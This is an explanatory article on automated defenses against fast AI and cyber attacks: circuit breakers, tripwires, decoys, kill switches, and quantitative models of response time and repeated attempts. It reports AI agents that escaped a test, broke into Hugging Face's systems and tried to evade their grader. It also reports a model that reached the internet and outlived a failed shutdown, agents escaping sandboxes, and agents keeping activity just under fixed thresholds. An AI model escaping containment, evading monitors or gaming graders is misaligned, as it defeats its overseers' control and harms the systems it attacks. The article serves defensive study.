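# Automated circuit breakers, tripwires and machine-speed defenses against fast AI action

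## What machine-speed defenses are and what they are meant to answer

Machine-speed defenses are automatic mechanisms that slow, isolate or stop harmful activity in a computer system before a person can review it. Stock exchanges, banks and network operators have relied on them for years. An exchange suspends trading when prices fall by a preset amount, a website blocks an address that sends too many login attempts, and a security program disconnects an infected laptop from the office network. People write the rules and are responsible for the results, but nobody approves each action.

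AI agents, which carry out tasks by running programs and using other software, now work inside networks and markets. An agent can try something, fail and try again many times while a human operator reads a single alert. Some people who study AI safety think this speed could let a capable AI system gain power that nobody else could check. Machine-speed defenses are the most direct answer to that worry.

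### The main kinds of defense

| Defense | What it is | Everyday example |
|---|---|---|
| Circuit breaker | A rule that automatically stops or pauses activity when a measured quantity crosses a set limit | The household switch that cuts the current when a circuit draws too much |
| Tripwire | A condition that legitimate activity should never meet, so that meeting it sets off an alarm or a stop | The alarm on a museum display case |
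| Rate limit | A cap on how many actions of one kind a user, program or machine may take in a given time | A phone that accepts only a few wrong passcodes before making its user wait |
| Containment | Cutting off a compromised machine, account or agent so that harm cannot spread from it | A bank's freeze on a stolen card |
| Monitor | A program, often itself an AI model, that reviews what another system does and raises alerts | Software that flags an unusual card payment |
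| Emergency stop | A mechanism for shutting down a running system on command or automatically | The red button beside an escalator |

A circuit breaker trips when a normal activity, such as a house drawing current, exceeds a limit that someone has chosen. A tripwire needs no such limit because it watches for something that should never happen, such as a visitor opening a display case, so one occurrence is enough to trigger it. Designers often combine several of the six defenses. For example, a monitor may raise the alert that leads to containment, and a rate limit may keep losses small until an emergency stop takes effect.

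Politicians usually call the emergency stop a kill switch, which suggests a single button. *AI Kill Switches* (Feldgoise, Chavez and Ji, 2026) describes a range of stops, from disconnecting one chip to disconnecting an entire data center, with broader stops causing more collateral damage. That damage is one reason false trips matter, in which a defense acts when nothing harmful was happening. Designers must also decide what happens when the defense itself fails. It can fail closed, like an electric lock that stays shut in a power cut, or fail open, like one that releases the door.

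In machine learning, "circuit breakers" also refers to an unrelated technique from Zou and colleagues (2024), which acts on a model's internal representations to interrupt harmful output as the model produces it.

### The argument from speed

In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom described the extreme case, a "speed superintelligence" that does what a human mind does, only faster. *Superintelligence 5*, a reading-group guide to the chapter, gives physical reasons to think such a mind is possible: electronic components run about ten million times faster than neurons and can exchange signals about two million times faster. In a passage that *On the potential of superfast minds* (2024) reproduces, Bostrom imagines a mind running at 10,000 times human speed. To that mind, a friend's dropped teacup would take hours to reach the carpet, long enough to order a replacement and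 read a couple of scientific papers. At a million times human speed, a software copy of a human brain could do a thousand years of intellectual work in one working day.

The argument that concerns defenders needs much smaller numbers than these. It goes in four steps:

1. An AI system acts much faster than people do, or runs as many copies at once, and so fits many attempts into the time that people need to respond to one.
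2. Each failed attempt costs it little.
3. For many purposes it needs only one success.
4. By the time people have noticed the success and agreed on what to do, the system may hold money, passwords or machines that make it harder to stop.

Lohn (2025), in *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance*, accepts much of the second and third steps for computer intrusion. Attackers can repeat a campaign until it works. If AI lets them make more attempts in the same period, defenders have to block a larger share to keep the number of break-ins constant.

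Lohn also gives two reasons why the steps may fail. First, a failed attempt sets the attacker back when it reveals their techniques or the machines they used, because the defender can then block the next attempt or disrupt the attacker directly. Second, a campaign moves no faster than its slowest part, so if an attacker must wait for an employee to open an email, speeding up the rest of the campaign gains little.

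The fourth step concerns human supervisors. *Who Can Say No?* (2026) treats time as a separate condition of human control, along with authority inside an organization and independent oversight from outside it. A person with full authority to halt a system has no control over the outcome if the halt comes too late to change it. According to *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), agents also generate so much activity that supervisors tire and trust the automation too readily, even when they can intervene anywhere in the system.

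### The reply from automation

People are slow to work out a response in the moment, but they can decide on one in advance. The reading-group guide to Bostrom gives the example of someone stealing chewing gum from a Target store. A large company is slow to work anything out, but an employee can step in at once because the company set up procedures months or years earlier and placed somebody there to follow them.

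*Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) turns this into a design rule for software. An accountable person defines an "action envelope", which sets out a class of actions that the machine may take at full speed and the limits on them. The envelope could include slowing a burst of logins with stolen passwords or quarantining a computer that is sending data out of the organization. People audit these actions afterward. Any action outside the envelope needs approval first, and the machine may not take it if it cannot wait. An action qualifies for the envelope if the organization can reverse it soon enough to tolerate a mistake. Automation is therefore a stronger defense when a reversible step can stop the harm than when only a drastic one would.

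Bruce Schneier, a security technologist, has defended a version of the reply for years. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Attack/Defense Balance* (2018), he wrote that defense was in a worse position than offense "precisely because of the human components". Attacks already ran at computer speed, while people still had to tell real attacks from false alarms and work out a response. Handing that work to computers would help defenders.

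Later events made the short-term part of this view more pessimistic. In *Autonomous AI Hacking and the Future of Cybersecurity* (2025), Schneier, Heather Adkins and Gadi Evron warned that AI agents able to hack at computer speed threatened to tip the balance completely toward attackers. They noted that an agent could be useful even if it beat people at only one of speed, scale, scope or sophistication. In an edited podcast interview in Rosenblatt's *How AI can boost defenders* (2026), Schneier expected attackers to gain more at first, because old software is full of flaws and attackers have no bureaucracy or procurement rules to slow them. He still favored defenders in the long term, expecting them to eventually match the speed that attackers already had.

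Much of Schneier's long-term optimism, though, rests on repair. *How Dangerous Is Anthropic's Mythos AI?* (2026) gives the example of Mozilla, which used Anthropic's Claude Mythos model to find 271 vulnerabilities in the Firefox browser and then fixed them. This is evidence that AI can leave attackers fewer ways in, but not that an automatic defense can stop an attacker who has found one. Schneier addresses that problem more directly in *Cybersecurity in the Age of Instant Software*, where the fallback for old software that nobody can reliably patch is an AI system that scans incoming traffic and blocks attacks before they arrive. The same essay lists whether attackers could manipulate the defensive AI itself as a large unknown.

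Lohn is more cautious about who gains, but supports the reply by arguing that attackers are already fast, so extra speed may help defenders more, especially in installing known fixes. But defenders also have to keep their systems running. If users tolerate one restart a day, a defense that needs a restart can adapt only once a day, however fast the program that designed it.

Government security agencies in the Five Eyes intelligence alliance (the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand) also advise organizations to use AI to watch for unusual behavior and respond faster to incidents, according to The Guardian's *Cybersecurity and the Gap Between Skill and Ability* (2026).

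### Acting, detecting, deciding and stopping

In these debates, "speed" can refer to how fast the attacker acts, or to how quickly the defender detects that something is wrong, decides what to do, or carries out the stop. The defender's three steps together make up the response time, which runs from the first harmful action until the action is stopped. A program that detects an intrusion in a millisecond and then waits an hour for a manager's approval has a response time of at least an hour.

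*The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026) describes a July 2026 incident in which about 1,200 AI agents found a way to communicate with each other and broke out to the internet during an internal OpenAI test of hacking ability. About 700 of them compromised the infrastructure of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The Washington Examiner's *Hugging Face says OpenAI agent was in system days before attack* reports more than 17,600 hacking actions between July 9 and July 13, an average of one every 20 to 25 seconds. A person can type a command that quickly, but can't keep it up around the clock for days.

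Willison records in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* that the agents gained administrator control of several groups of Hugging Face's computers in under 13 hours. Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion without knowing who was behind it, and disclosed it on July 16. OpenAI realized only on July 20 that its own agents were responsible. Hugging Face could cut off access to its own systems without that knowledge, but OpenAI needed it to halt the agents.

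Perez describes an accident in which the delay came from deciding to act. In February 2026, a man fell at the foot of an escalator in a station near Boston, and his clothing caught in the steps. Riders saw him, so detection took no time, and the marked red button would have stopped the escalator at once. Nobody pressed it for more than twenty minutes, and the man died ten days later.

Stopping an AI system can also be slow. An agent that has handed work to other agents may leave them running after it shuts down. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* therefore recommends that a coordinating agent pass the shutdown signal to its sub-agents, and that every agent have a time limit in case the signal never arrives. Perez's survey of AI incidents suggests that operators often lack the capacity to stop their agents. Two language models coded the cases and found no stop in roughly eighty percent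 of the 1,213 that Perez retained. Where a stop had been possible, the missing element was mostly legal or institutional for informational, economic and societal harms, and mostly technical for agentic systems.

### Accidents and adaptive attackers

Much of the experience with automatic defenses comes from accidents and runaway processes, such as a faulty trading program, a wave of panicked selling, or a script stuck in a loop. These can do great damage, but they do not adjust to avoid triggering the defense, just as electric current does not adjust to stay just under a breaker's rating.

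An adaptive attacker studies a defense and changes its behavior to avoid or exploit it. For example, a bank might cap daily withdrawals on each card to limit the loss when one is stolen. A gang that knows the cap can withdraw slightly less than the limit from each of a hundred cards. Even if the cap had worked perfectly against ordinary theft, the bank could infer almost nothing from that record about how well it would work against the gang. The record could even mislead the bank, because a gang that stays under the limit never trips the cap.

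AI systems can fall into either class. An agent that repeats a mistaken command ten thousand times is a runaway process, and a simple rate limit may be enough to contain it. According to Perez, the new problem with AI agents is that a sufficiently capable one could act strategically against an attempt to stop it. *Who Can Say No?* cites a United Nations panel's warning that safeguards may fail once AI systems can understand and plan around them. The agents in the July incident had no orders to attack Hugging Face, and in that sense the episode was an accident. But they also tried to evade the automated program that graded their test, as an adaptive attacker would.

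*Regulating AI Agents* (2026) notes that somebody has to foresee the event that should trigger a kill switch and specify it in advance. Designers of machine-speed defenses face the same difficulty even without an opponent, and an adaptive attacker makes it harder by looking for events that nobody specified.

### Circuit breakers for an economy of agents

The most detailed proposal to apply market-style circuit breakers to AI comes from Google DeepMind. *Distributional AGI Safety* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) considers the possibility that artificial general intelligence, an AI able to do any task that people routinely do, will first appear as a network of narrower agents that trade services with each other. No single agent would have the full range of abilities, so testing agents one at a time could fail to detect the network's general intelligence. The paper proposes confining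 such agents to a regulated market, with gates between it and the outside world.

Automated monitoring would look for signs of a cascade, such as a sudden rise in transactions between agents, one group of agents taking an unusual share of resources, or a jump in how fast agents create new tools. The lowest tier of response would raise transaction costs or impose rate limits on particular fast-moving agents or one part of the market, and the highest would pause all non-essential activity. A halt would automatically send the anomaly for analysis, and full activity would resume only after somebody had classified the problem and, where necessary, contained it.

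Agents may interact far more often than people can follow, so Tomašev and colleagues suggest that some automated overseers may also need permission to interrupt agents at superhuman speed. The system would have to track every task an interrupted agent had passed to others and provide a safe way to restart if the interruption was a mistake.

They expect advanced agents to learn to keep their activity just below any fixed threshold, for instance by spacing out bursts of transactions. They therefore want trigger conditions that change over time and are hidden from market participants. But honest participants cannot see the limits either, and may run into them by accident. All this also requires central machinery, and whoever took control of it, whether a powerful company or the agents themselves, could switch the safeguards off or turn them against others.

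No experiment yet shows how this design would perform, and Tomašev and colleagues acknowledge that many of the measures still need development. The proposal does answer the simplest form of the argument from speed, because its first response would not wait for a person. It leaves open what happens if the agents it is meant to constrain find gaps that its designers failed to close.

A similar doubt applies to Bostrom's methods for controlling an AI, which include tripwires. SuperSummary describes these as automatic diagnostics that shut the system down when they detect dangerous activity. *Superintelligence 13*, another installment of the reading-group guide, says such methods seem only to stall a superintelligence, but adds that this may be too pessimistic. Even a delay has some value if people use the time.

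Matching an attacker's speed also does not make the two sides equal. Lohn imagines a superior defensive AI that has found and blocked a million possible methods of attack, facing an inferior attacker that has found only a thousand. If even one of the thousand is missing from the million, the attacker has a way in. If the better AI instead finds everything the weaker one finds and more, only an attacker of equal ability has a chance. Which case is closer to the truth depends on the system under attack and on how many attempts the defenses allow, so it remains to be settled what advantage the faster or more capable side keeps when both automate.

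## Working out how much time and how many attempts the attacker gets

To judge whether a defense is fast enough, a designer has to estimate how much harm an attack can do before the defense stops it. The calculation starts with the response time:

response time = detection time + decision time + execution time

In a steady attack, harm grows in proportion to time:

harm = harm rate × response time

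Suppose an intruder copies one customer record every second. The company takes 10 minutes to notice, 45 minutes to decide to disconnect the server and 5 minutes to do it. The response time is 60 minutes, and the intruder leaves with 3,600 records. Halving the response time would halve the loss. (These figures are hypothetical, as are those in the later examples that name no source.)

The AI agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 took roughly 17,600 recorded actions, or about 160 an hour. At that pace, a response that takes an hour allows about 160 actions, and one that takes five minutes allows about 14. But the number of actions is a poor measure of harm. Most of these actions failed, as Fortune (2026) reported, and a Hugging Face employee said that the agents only simulated their destructive commands to the cloud service. A designer using the formula has to count harmful results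 instead, such as records copied or passwords stolen.

### Attacks that spread

Some attacks use each machine they capture to capture others, so the harm grows by doubling. If an attack holds N₀ machines at the start and has a doubling time of d, then after time t it holds

N(t) = N₀ × 2^(t/d)

The Slammer worm, also called Sapphire, shows how fast an automated attack can spread. A worm is a program that copies itself from computer to computer, and Slammer began doing so on January 25, 2003, through a flaw in Microsoft's database software. The number of infected machines doubled about every 8.5 seconds in the first minute, according to *The Spread of the Sapphire/Slammer Worm* (Moore, Paxson and colleagues, 2003). The worm infected at least 75,000 machines and reached more than 90 percent of the vulnerable ones within 10 minutes.

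The table applies the formula to a worm with Slammer's doubling time that starts from a single machine.

| Response time | Doublings | Machines infected |
|---|---|---|
| 10 seconds | 1.2 | about 2 |
| 60 seconds | 7.1 | about 130 |
| 120 seconds | 14.1 | about 18,000 |

Cutting the response time from two minutes to one reduces the number of infected machines by a factor of more than 130. In a steady attack, the same change would only halve the harm.

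A designer can also solve the formula for the time available. To keep the worm below 100 machines, the defense has about 56 seconds. Raising the limit to 200 machines adds only 8.5 seconds. If the attacker starts with ten machines rather than one, the 56 seconds shrink to 28.

These results are very sensitive to the doubling time. Moore and colleagues give a margin of one second either way, which puts the two-minute figure anywhere between about 6,300 and 66,000 machines. They also estimate that each infected machine initially infected about seven others a minute. With continuous growth, that rate would imply a doubling time of about six seconds, and about 1,100 infected machines after one minute instead of 130. The table is therefore only a guide to orders of magnitude.

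The formula also ignores saturation. After three minutes it gives about 2.4 million machines, some thirty times as many as Slammer is known to have infected. Slammer chose internet addresses at random, so as it spread, more of its attempts reached machines it had already infected. Its own traffic also slowed it by clogging the network. Assuming 75,000 vulnerable machines in all, accounting for the shrinking supply of targets lowers the two-minute estimate from about 18,000 to about 14,000. The formula is good enough for the early period, when a defense can do the most good.

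Because the worm searches at random, each copy takes longer to find a vulnerable machine when there are fewer of them. Microsoft had released the necessary fix about six months before the attack. If owners had installed it on half of the vulnerable machines, the doubling time would have been about 17 seconds, and a 60-second response would have left about 12 infected machines instead of 130. Repairing software in advance can therefore give defenders more time to respond, as well as protecting the repaired machines.

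People reacted to the Slammer worm quickly by ordinary standards, and within an hour many sites were blocking the kind of traffic it used. Conditions for blocking were close to ideal, because the traffic was easy to recognize and few important services used the same channel. But even the earliest blocks came long after the worm had infected almost every machine it could. Slammer carried no destructive program, and most of the damage came from the congestion it caused. That congestion continued after the worm had finished spreading, so the late blocks still helped by relieving it.

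The same researchers' *Inside the Slammer Worm* (2003) concluded that administrators could not respond to a worm this fast and that defenses had to be automatic. The article also describes a worse case, in which a worm stops searching once it has infected everything and leaves more than 75,000 machines dormant and ready for later use. If Slammer had spread for only ten minutes, identifying the attack would probably have taken hours or days.

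### Why the slowest stage governs

In the example of the stolen records, deciding takes 45 of the 60 minutes. Detection software that worked 100 times faster would cut detection from 10 minutes to 6 seconds, but the response time would still be about 50 minutes. Even if detection and execution took no time, the intruder would have 45 minutes. Letting a program make the decision in one second would cut the response time to about 15 minutes. Detection would then be the slowest stage and the next one to improve.

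The slowest stage varies from case to case, but detection can take weeks. Mandiant, Google's incident-response business, found that the median time attackers spent inside a network before anyone noticed rose from 11 days to 14 in the cases it investigated in 2025. It attributed the rise largely to long-term espionage and to operations involving North Korean IT workers. If a victim takes two weeks to notice an intruder, disconnecting a machine in a millisecond rather than an hour makes almost no difference.

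Part of the problem at Hugging Face seems to have been getting an alert to a person. According to the company's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), an AI system that sorts security alerts flagged the intrusion, which had spread through several groups of internal computers over a weekend. The company has since changed its alerts so that a serious one reaches a responder within minutes on any day of the week. Its investigators also lost time when they tried to analyze the attack with commercial AI models, because the providers' safety filters unexpectedly blocked the requests for containing real attack commands. The investigators switched to a model they could run themselves, and then did in hours what they said would usually take days.

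Carrying out a shutdown can also be the slow stage. In September 2026, OpenAI's monitoring took 15 minutes to flag a model that had reached the internet, but the automatic shutdown failed and the model kept running for another two and a half hours, according to Forkast's *OpenAI Paused RL Training After a Model Found the Internet* (2026).

The designer then compares the total response time with the time the attacker needs. The security company CrowdStrike (2026) reports that in 2025 criminal intruders took an average of 29 minutes to move from the first machine they entered to others, and that the fastest took 27 seconds. The company in the example, with its 60-minute response, would usually be too late to stop such an intruder from spreading. With an automatic decision and a 15-minute response, it would beat the average intruder but not the fastest. The average is therefore a poor target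 when one fast intruder can do most of the damage.

Attackers have also removed some of their own delays. Criminal groups often specialize, with one group breaking in and another using the access, for example to install ransomware. The median time between the break-in and the handover fell from more than eight hours in 2022 to 22 seconds in 2025, according to Google Cloud's *M-Trends 2026* (2026). The first group now often installs the second group's tools during the break-in. A security team that leaves minor alerts until the afternoon can no longer safely assume, as it once could, that it will deal with many of them before the second group arrives.

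The attacker's slowest stage limits the attack in the same way, as Lohn noted. Slammer spread quickly because it removed a slow stage that had limited an earlier worm, Code Red. Code Red infected more than 359,000 machines in July 2001, with a doubling time of about 37 minutes. It had to open a connection to each new address and wait for a reply. Slammer fitted into a single 404-byte packet that could infect a machine on arrival, so it could send the next packet without waiting. Each copy tried about 4,000 addresses a second on average in the early phase. Slammer was limited instead by network capacity, which was slowing its growth after about three minutes.

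Starting from one machine and with nothing to slow it, a worm with Code Red's doubling time would need about ten hours to reach 75,000 machines. A worm with Slammer's doubling time would need less than two and a half minutes. Defenders who took an hour to respond would find about three machines infected by the slower worm, but the faster one would have finished spreading long before they responded.

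### When both sides speed up

Suppose AI makes the intruder in the stolen-records example ten times faster, so that it copies ten records a second. If the company also speeds up every stage of its response tenfold, the response time falls to 6 minutes and the loss stays at 3,600 records. Likewise, in a spreading attack, dividing both the response time and the doubling time by ten leaves the number of doublings, and so the number of infected machines, unchanged.

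This works only if every stage speeds up. If the company makes two of its three stages ten times faster but a manager still needs 45 minutes to approve the disconnection, the response takes 46.5 minutes and the intruder copies 27,900 records, nearly eight times as many as before either side had the new tools.

One slow stage does even more damage when an attack spreads. With a doubling time of 10 minutes and a response time of 60 minutes, an attack that starts from one machine reaches 64. If both sides become ten times faster, it still reaches 64. But if everything becomes ten times faster except the defender's decision, which still takes 45 minutes, the attack has time for more than 46 doublings, enough to infect every vulnerable machine it can reach.

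If a defender keeps up with the attacker at every stage, the harm per attack stays constant, but total harm still rises if the attacker uses the extra speed to launch more attacks.

### Counting attempts

A simple illustrative model, not taken from a study, shows how much repeated attempts help an attacker. Each attempt succeeds with probability p. If an attempt fails, the defender catches it with probability q and permanently locks the attacker out. An attacker who fails without being caught tries again.

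Take p as 1 percent and q as 5 percent, and imagine 10,000 attackers making their first try. On average 100 succeed and 9,900 fail. The defender catches 5 percent of the failures, which is 495 attackers, and the other 9,405 try again with the same odds. Every round therefore produces successes and lockouts in the ratio of 100 to 495. The overall chance of success is 100 divided by 595, or about 17 percent. In general it is

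overall success = p / (p + q − pq)

An attacker whose tries fail 99 times in 100 thus wins about one time in six. When p and q are both small, the attacker's chance of winning depends almost entirely on their ratio. Defenders can reduce that chance to about 9 percent by either halving p, for instance by repairing software flaws, or doubling q by improving detection.

So far the lockout has been immediate. Now suppose it takes effect 100 tries late, because a person must approve it or the order takes time to reach every machine. To stop the attacker, the defender must first catch a failed try before any try succeeds, which happens about 83 percent of the time. The next 100 tries must then all fail, which has a probability of 0.99 to the power of 100, or about 37 percent. Multiplying the two gives the defender about a 30 percent chance of stopping the attacker, so the attacker succeeds about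 70 percent of the time.

With ten independent attackers and no delay, the defender has to stop all ten. If the chance of stopping each one is 0.83, the chance of stopping them all is 0.83 to the tenth power, or about 16 percent, so at least one gets through about 84 percent of the time.

| Tries made before the lockout takes effect | One attacker succeeds | At least one of ten succeeds |
|---|---|---|
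| 0 | 17% | 84% |
| 10 | 25% | 94% |
| 100 | 70% | over 99.99% |

At the average pace of the Hugging Face intrusion, counting each action as a try, an attacker would need about 37 minutes to make 100 tries. An attacker ten times faster would need less than four. A lockout procedure that takes a fixed number of minutes therefore becomes weaker as attackers get faster.

The delay also changes which improvements are worth making. With a lockout 100 tries late, doubling q reduces the attacker's chance only from 70 to 67 percent. Even a perfect detector, which caught the first failed try, would leave it at 64 percent, because the attacker could still make 100 more tries before the lockout. Halving p would reduce the chance to 45 percent, and shortening the delay to ten tries would reduce it to 25 percent. The defender should therefore spend money on a faster lockout or on fewer flaws before buying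 better detection.

### What the attempts model leaves out

The model assumes that attempts are independent, but in practice they are often correlated. If one system in a hundred has a certain flaw, an attack that always works on systems with the flaw and never on others has a 1 percent chance of succeeding on the first try against a randomly chosen system, just as in the model. Repeating the attack on the same system doesn't raise that chance, and neither does adding ten attackers who all rely on the same flaw, however fast they are. Repetition helps when success depends partly on chance or when the attempts differ, as when an attacker guesses passwords or an AI agent tries a different method each time.

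If early failures taught an attacker enough to raise p from 1 to 5 percent, its chance of success from then on, with an immediate lockout, would be about 51 percent instead of 17. The agents in the July incident learned from each other, exchanging more than 70,000 messages and files, according to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). Some ran experiments that risked failing their own task to gather information for the rest, and together they reached milestones that none could have reached alone. Ten agents that share what they find are therefore more dangerous than the ten independent attackers in the table.

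Defenders can share information too, and Lohn points out that a failed attempt may expose the attacker's techniques. If catching one of the ten attackers lets the defender lock out all ten at once, the ten are in effect a single attacker who tries more often. Their combined chance of success then falls from 84 percent back to 17, provided that their tries come one at a time and the lockout is immediate.

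The model also assumes that one success is enough, but many intrusions need several in a row. The agents that attacked Hugging Face had to take over a machine at another company, then get their code running inside Hugging Face, and then gain administrator control. If an attacker must pass three separate barriers and has a 17 percent chance at each, the chance of passing all three is about half of one percent. That calculation assumes the barriers fail independently. If one stolen administrator password opens all three, the chance of passing them rises to the chance of stealing that password.

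Finally, a designer has to decide what counts as a try before estimating p and q. If each of the 17,600 recorded actions had been a try, and the defender had caught 5 percent of failures, the agents would have lasted about 20 failures on average. They lasted far longer, so the chance of being caught per action must have been much lower. One likely reason is that they worked from the other company's machine, whose logs Hugging Face obtained only while countering the intrusion. *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026) quotes a timeline in which the company's investigators sorted the actions into about 6,280 clusters. A cluster may be closer to a separate try, but a 5 percent chance of being caught per cluster would still have ended the attack early.

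## Choosing what sets the defense off

A defense cannot respond until something triggers it. Designers choose among four main kinds of trigger, each with its own blind spot.

| Trigger | Example | What it misses | Typical false trip |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed threshold | A limit of 100 copied customer records a minute | Harm that stays under the limit | An unusually busy day |
| Fixed rule | The payroll server may never connect to the internet | Harmful actions that nobody thought to forbid | An emergency repair that breaks the rule |
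| Statistical detection | An alert when an account behaves unlike its own past | Attacks that resemble normal work | An employee who changes jobs |
| Decoy | A fake password that no employee or program uses | An attacker who never touches it | A backup program that opens every file |

A fixed threshold, the kind market halts use, trips as soon as a count crosses a limit. The intruder in the earlier example copies one record a second, or 60 a minute, and would never reach a limit of 100 a minute. A limit of 50 would catch the intruder in under a minute, but it would also trip when an employee exported 60 addresses for a mailing.

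A fixed rule fires on the first forbidden action. If the rule is part of the software that carries out the action, it can block the action before any harm occurs. In *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, Axelsson (2000) describes a related method, signature detection, which looks for known attack patterns. It is quick and efficient, but it has difficulty detecting new attacks and needs frequent updates. A badly written rule also blocks the same legitimate task every time until somebody rewrites the rule.

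Statistical detection, or anomaly detection, learns what each user or machine normally does and flags departures from it. Axelsson notes that it may catch new attacks and abuses of legitimate access, which are hard to describe in rules. Once trained, it can score an action almost instantly, but one odd action is weak evidence of an attack. An AI monitor's judgment that an agent is behaving suspiciously is also weak evidence.

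Decoys include fake machines, often called honeypots, and fake credentials or files, called honeytokens or canaries. They set off an alarm when somebody touches or uses them, so a fast attacker can trigger them sooner than a slow one. *Somebody Is Hunting For Your AI API Keys* (hrbrmstr, 2026) reports that one operator stole 53 fake cloud credentials from a group of decoy servers over six days. The operator's script set off the alarm by trying to use the credentials within ten seconds of each theft.

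### The base-rate problem

Suppose a company's systems carry out a million actions a day, ten of them harmful. A detector catches 99 percent of the harmful actions and wrongly flags only 0.1 percent of the harmless ones. On an average day it produces:

- about 10 true alerts (99 percent of 10)
- about 1,000 false alerts (0.1 percent of 999,990)

Only about one alert in 100 is true, even though the detector is right about 99.9 percent of all actions. Overlooking how rare the harmful actions are is called the base-rate fallacy. In general,

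share of alerts that are true = hd / (hd + (1 − h)f)

where h is the share of actions that are harmful, d is the detection rate and f is the false alarm rate.

Catching more of the harmful actions hardly raises the share of alerts that are true, because a detector that caught all ten would still produce 1,000 false alerts. Reducing the false alarm rate to one in 100,000 would leave about ten false alerts, so about half of all alerts would be true.

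Axelsson considered a similar case, in which a small office's computers produce a million log records a day, 20 of them from intrusions. If a detector catches all 20 but also flags one in 1,000 harmless records, only about 2 percent of its alarms are true. If it flags one in 100,000, about two thirds are true. Based on studies of power station and factory operators, Axelsson thought most operators would stop trusting an alarm well before half its warnings were false. Axelsson also expected the problem to grow, because faster computers produce more harmless records and intrusions were unlikely to increase at the same rate. Erbacher (2022), in *Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity*, found that the problem remained.

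Requiring two detectors to agree can greatly reduce false alerts. If both have the error rates above and their mistakes are independent, false alerts fall from 1,000 a day to one, while true alerts fall only from 9.9 to 9.8. But detectors often make the same mistakes. For example, a harmless backup at an unusual hour may trigger both.

The base-rate problem matters more when the response is automatic. If a person spends five minutes checking each alert before acting, a day's alerts take about 84 hours, which is more than ten people can do in a working day. That is expensive, and a real attack may continue while its alert waits in the queue, but each false alert takes only five minutes of somebody's time. If the detector instead disconnects every account it flags, it interrupts legitimate work 1,000 times a day to stop ten harmful actions, and a company would probably turn it off within days.

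### Why decoys largely escape it

Legitimate users have no reason to touch a decoy, so its false alarm rate can be extremely low. Suppose only one in ten million harmless actions touches a decoy, and the decoys catch half of the harmful actions. The company then gets about five true alerts a day and one false alert every ten days, so about 98 percent of the alerts are true. This makes the decoys a much safer basis for automatic action than the detector, even though they miss far more attacks.

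Decoys cause few false alarms only if legitimate programs avoid them. Designers can exempt a backup program, but AI agents are less predictable. *Optional Traps* (Ghifiardi, 2026) describes a test in which a legitimate AI agent had the correct key in its instructions but instead used a fake key it found, which looked like a leak, and lost its access. Ghifiardi therefore treats an agent's use of bait as strong but not conclusive evidence.

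### Tests against human attackers

The Tularosa study tested decoys on professional red-teamers, whom organizations hire to attack their own networks. In *Examining the Efficacy of Decoy-based and Psychological Cyber Deception*, Ferguson-Walter, Major and colleagues (2021) analyzed the results for 123 of them. Each spent a day attacking a separate copy of a simulated network with 50 real machines. For 60 of them, the network also contained 50 decoys, and half of these 60 read in their instructions that there might be deception.

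All the participants who faced decoys set off an alert before they reported breaking into a real machine. The first alert came after an average of 21 minutes for participants who had not been warned and 12 minutes for those who had. The warned participants seem to have gone looking for the deception. The decoys also wasted the attackers' effort, since 52 percent of the commands that contained a machine's address named a decoy. There was evidence of stolen files for 13 participants without decoys and six with them, a difference just short of the usual standard for statistical significance.

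Only one participant correctly identified any decoys, and that person also mistook several real machines for fakes. The decoys were simple and answered scans but could not be broken into, so more realistic ones might have worked better.

The result applies mainly to attackers who explore the network. Any message to a decoy set off an alert, so scanning the whole network would trigger one. An attacker who already knew which machine to attack might have avoided every decoy. The simulated network also lacked the mistakes and untidy habits of real users, so the study could not show how often legitimate work would trip a decoy.

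### Tests against AI agents

Anthropic's *Containing AI agents with honeytokens* (December 2026) describes using decoys, called honeytokens, to detect and stop agents that exceed their assigned task or escape from a sandbox, the closed environment they are supposed to work in. Pogorelec (2026), in *Anthropic tests digital tripwires for AI agents escaping their sandboxes*, reports that honeytokens would have interrupted 93 percent of escapes in a replay of tests. The test setups were deliberately weak and the figure is an estimate, so the rate in live use could differ.

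In a November experiment, described in *A Gingerbread House for LLM Agents*, Roh, Ryu and colleagues (2026) tested such a defense by setting AI attackers against web applications with serious flaws. They did not tell the attackers what the flaws were. Before each attack, an AI model read the application's code and planned fake pages, fake credentials and a list of places where an attack was likely. A simpler program then watched the incoming requests. Once it identified a visitor as an attacker, it sent all that visitor's new requests to an isolated copy of the application.

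The two attackers were Claude Opus 4.8 and ARTEX, a framework for running teams of attacking agents. Criminals and spies used ARTEX in real intrusions in 2026.

| Attacker | Tasks | Real application compromised, no defense | Real application compromised, with defense |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 40 | 26 | 5 |
| ARTEX | The same 40 | 20 | 0 |
| ARTEX | 20 new ones | 15 | 0 |

Only 31 of the 40 defended runs in the middle row were valid, but the attackers did not compromise the real application in any of the invalid runs that the researchers recorded. The program typically identified ARTEX after five or six requests, which took 20 to 27 seconds. ARTEX's attacks often still worked, but they affected the copy rather than the real application.

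Fake pages and other decoys caught the attacker in only 23 of the 51 valid ARTEX runs. In the other 28, the attacker triggered the defense by attacking a place on the planning model's list, which is closer to a fixed rule. Roh and colleagues also did not test whether simply blocking the attacker would have worked as well.

After each of 117 defended runs, a harmless program followed links through the application. The defense never classified it as an attacker but twice marked it as suspect, because broken links had produced enough errors to cross a fixed threshold. Real users also log in, search and upload files, so they might cause more false trips.

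Ghifiardi separated the effect of a decoy from that of an ordinary repair. A small AI model attacked a web service that leaked a real key, and stole the protected records in all 20 sessions. When Ghifiardi closed the leak, the model stole them in none of 20. When a fake key replaced the real one, the model again stole no records, and the defense automatically cut it off in 19 sessions. The decoy identified the attacker but prevented no more thefts than the repair did. In a separate test with a decoy login, the defense refused the attacker's next request for records within 303 milliseconds of the login attempt.

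The placement of the decoys made a large difference. In two earlier sessions, Ghifiardi put them beside the real leak, and the attacking model ignored them and took the real key. Decoys are more useful in places an attacker has to pass through.

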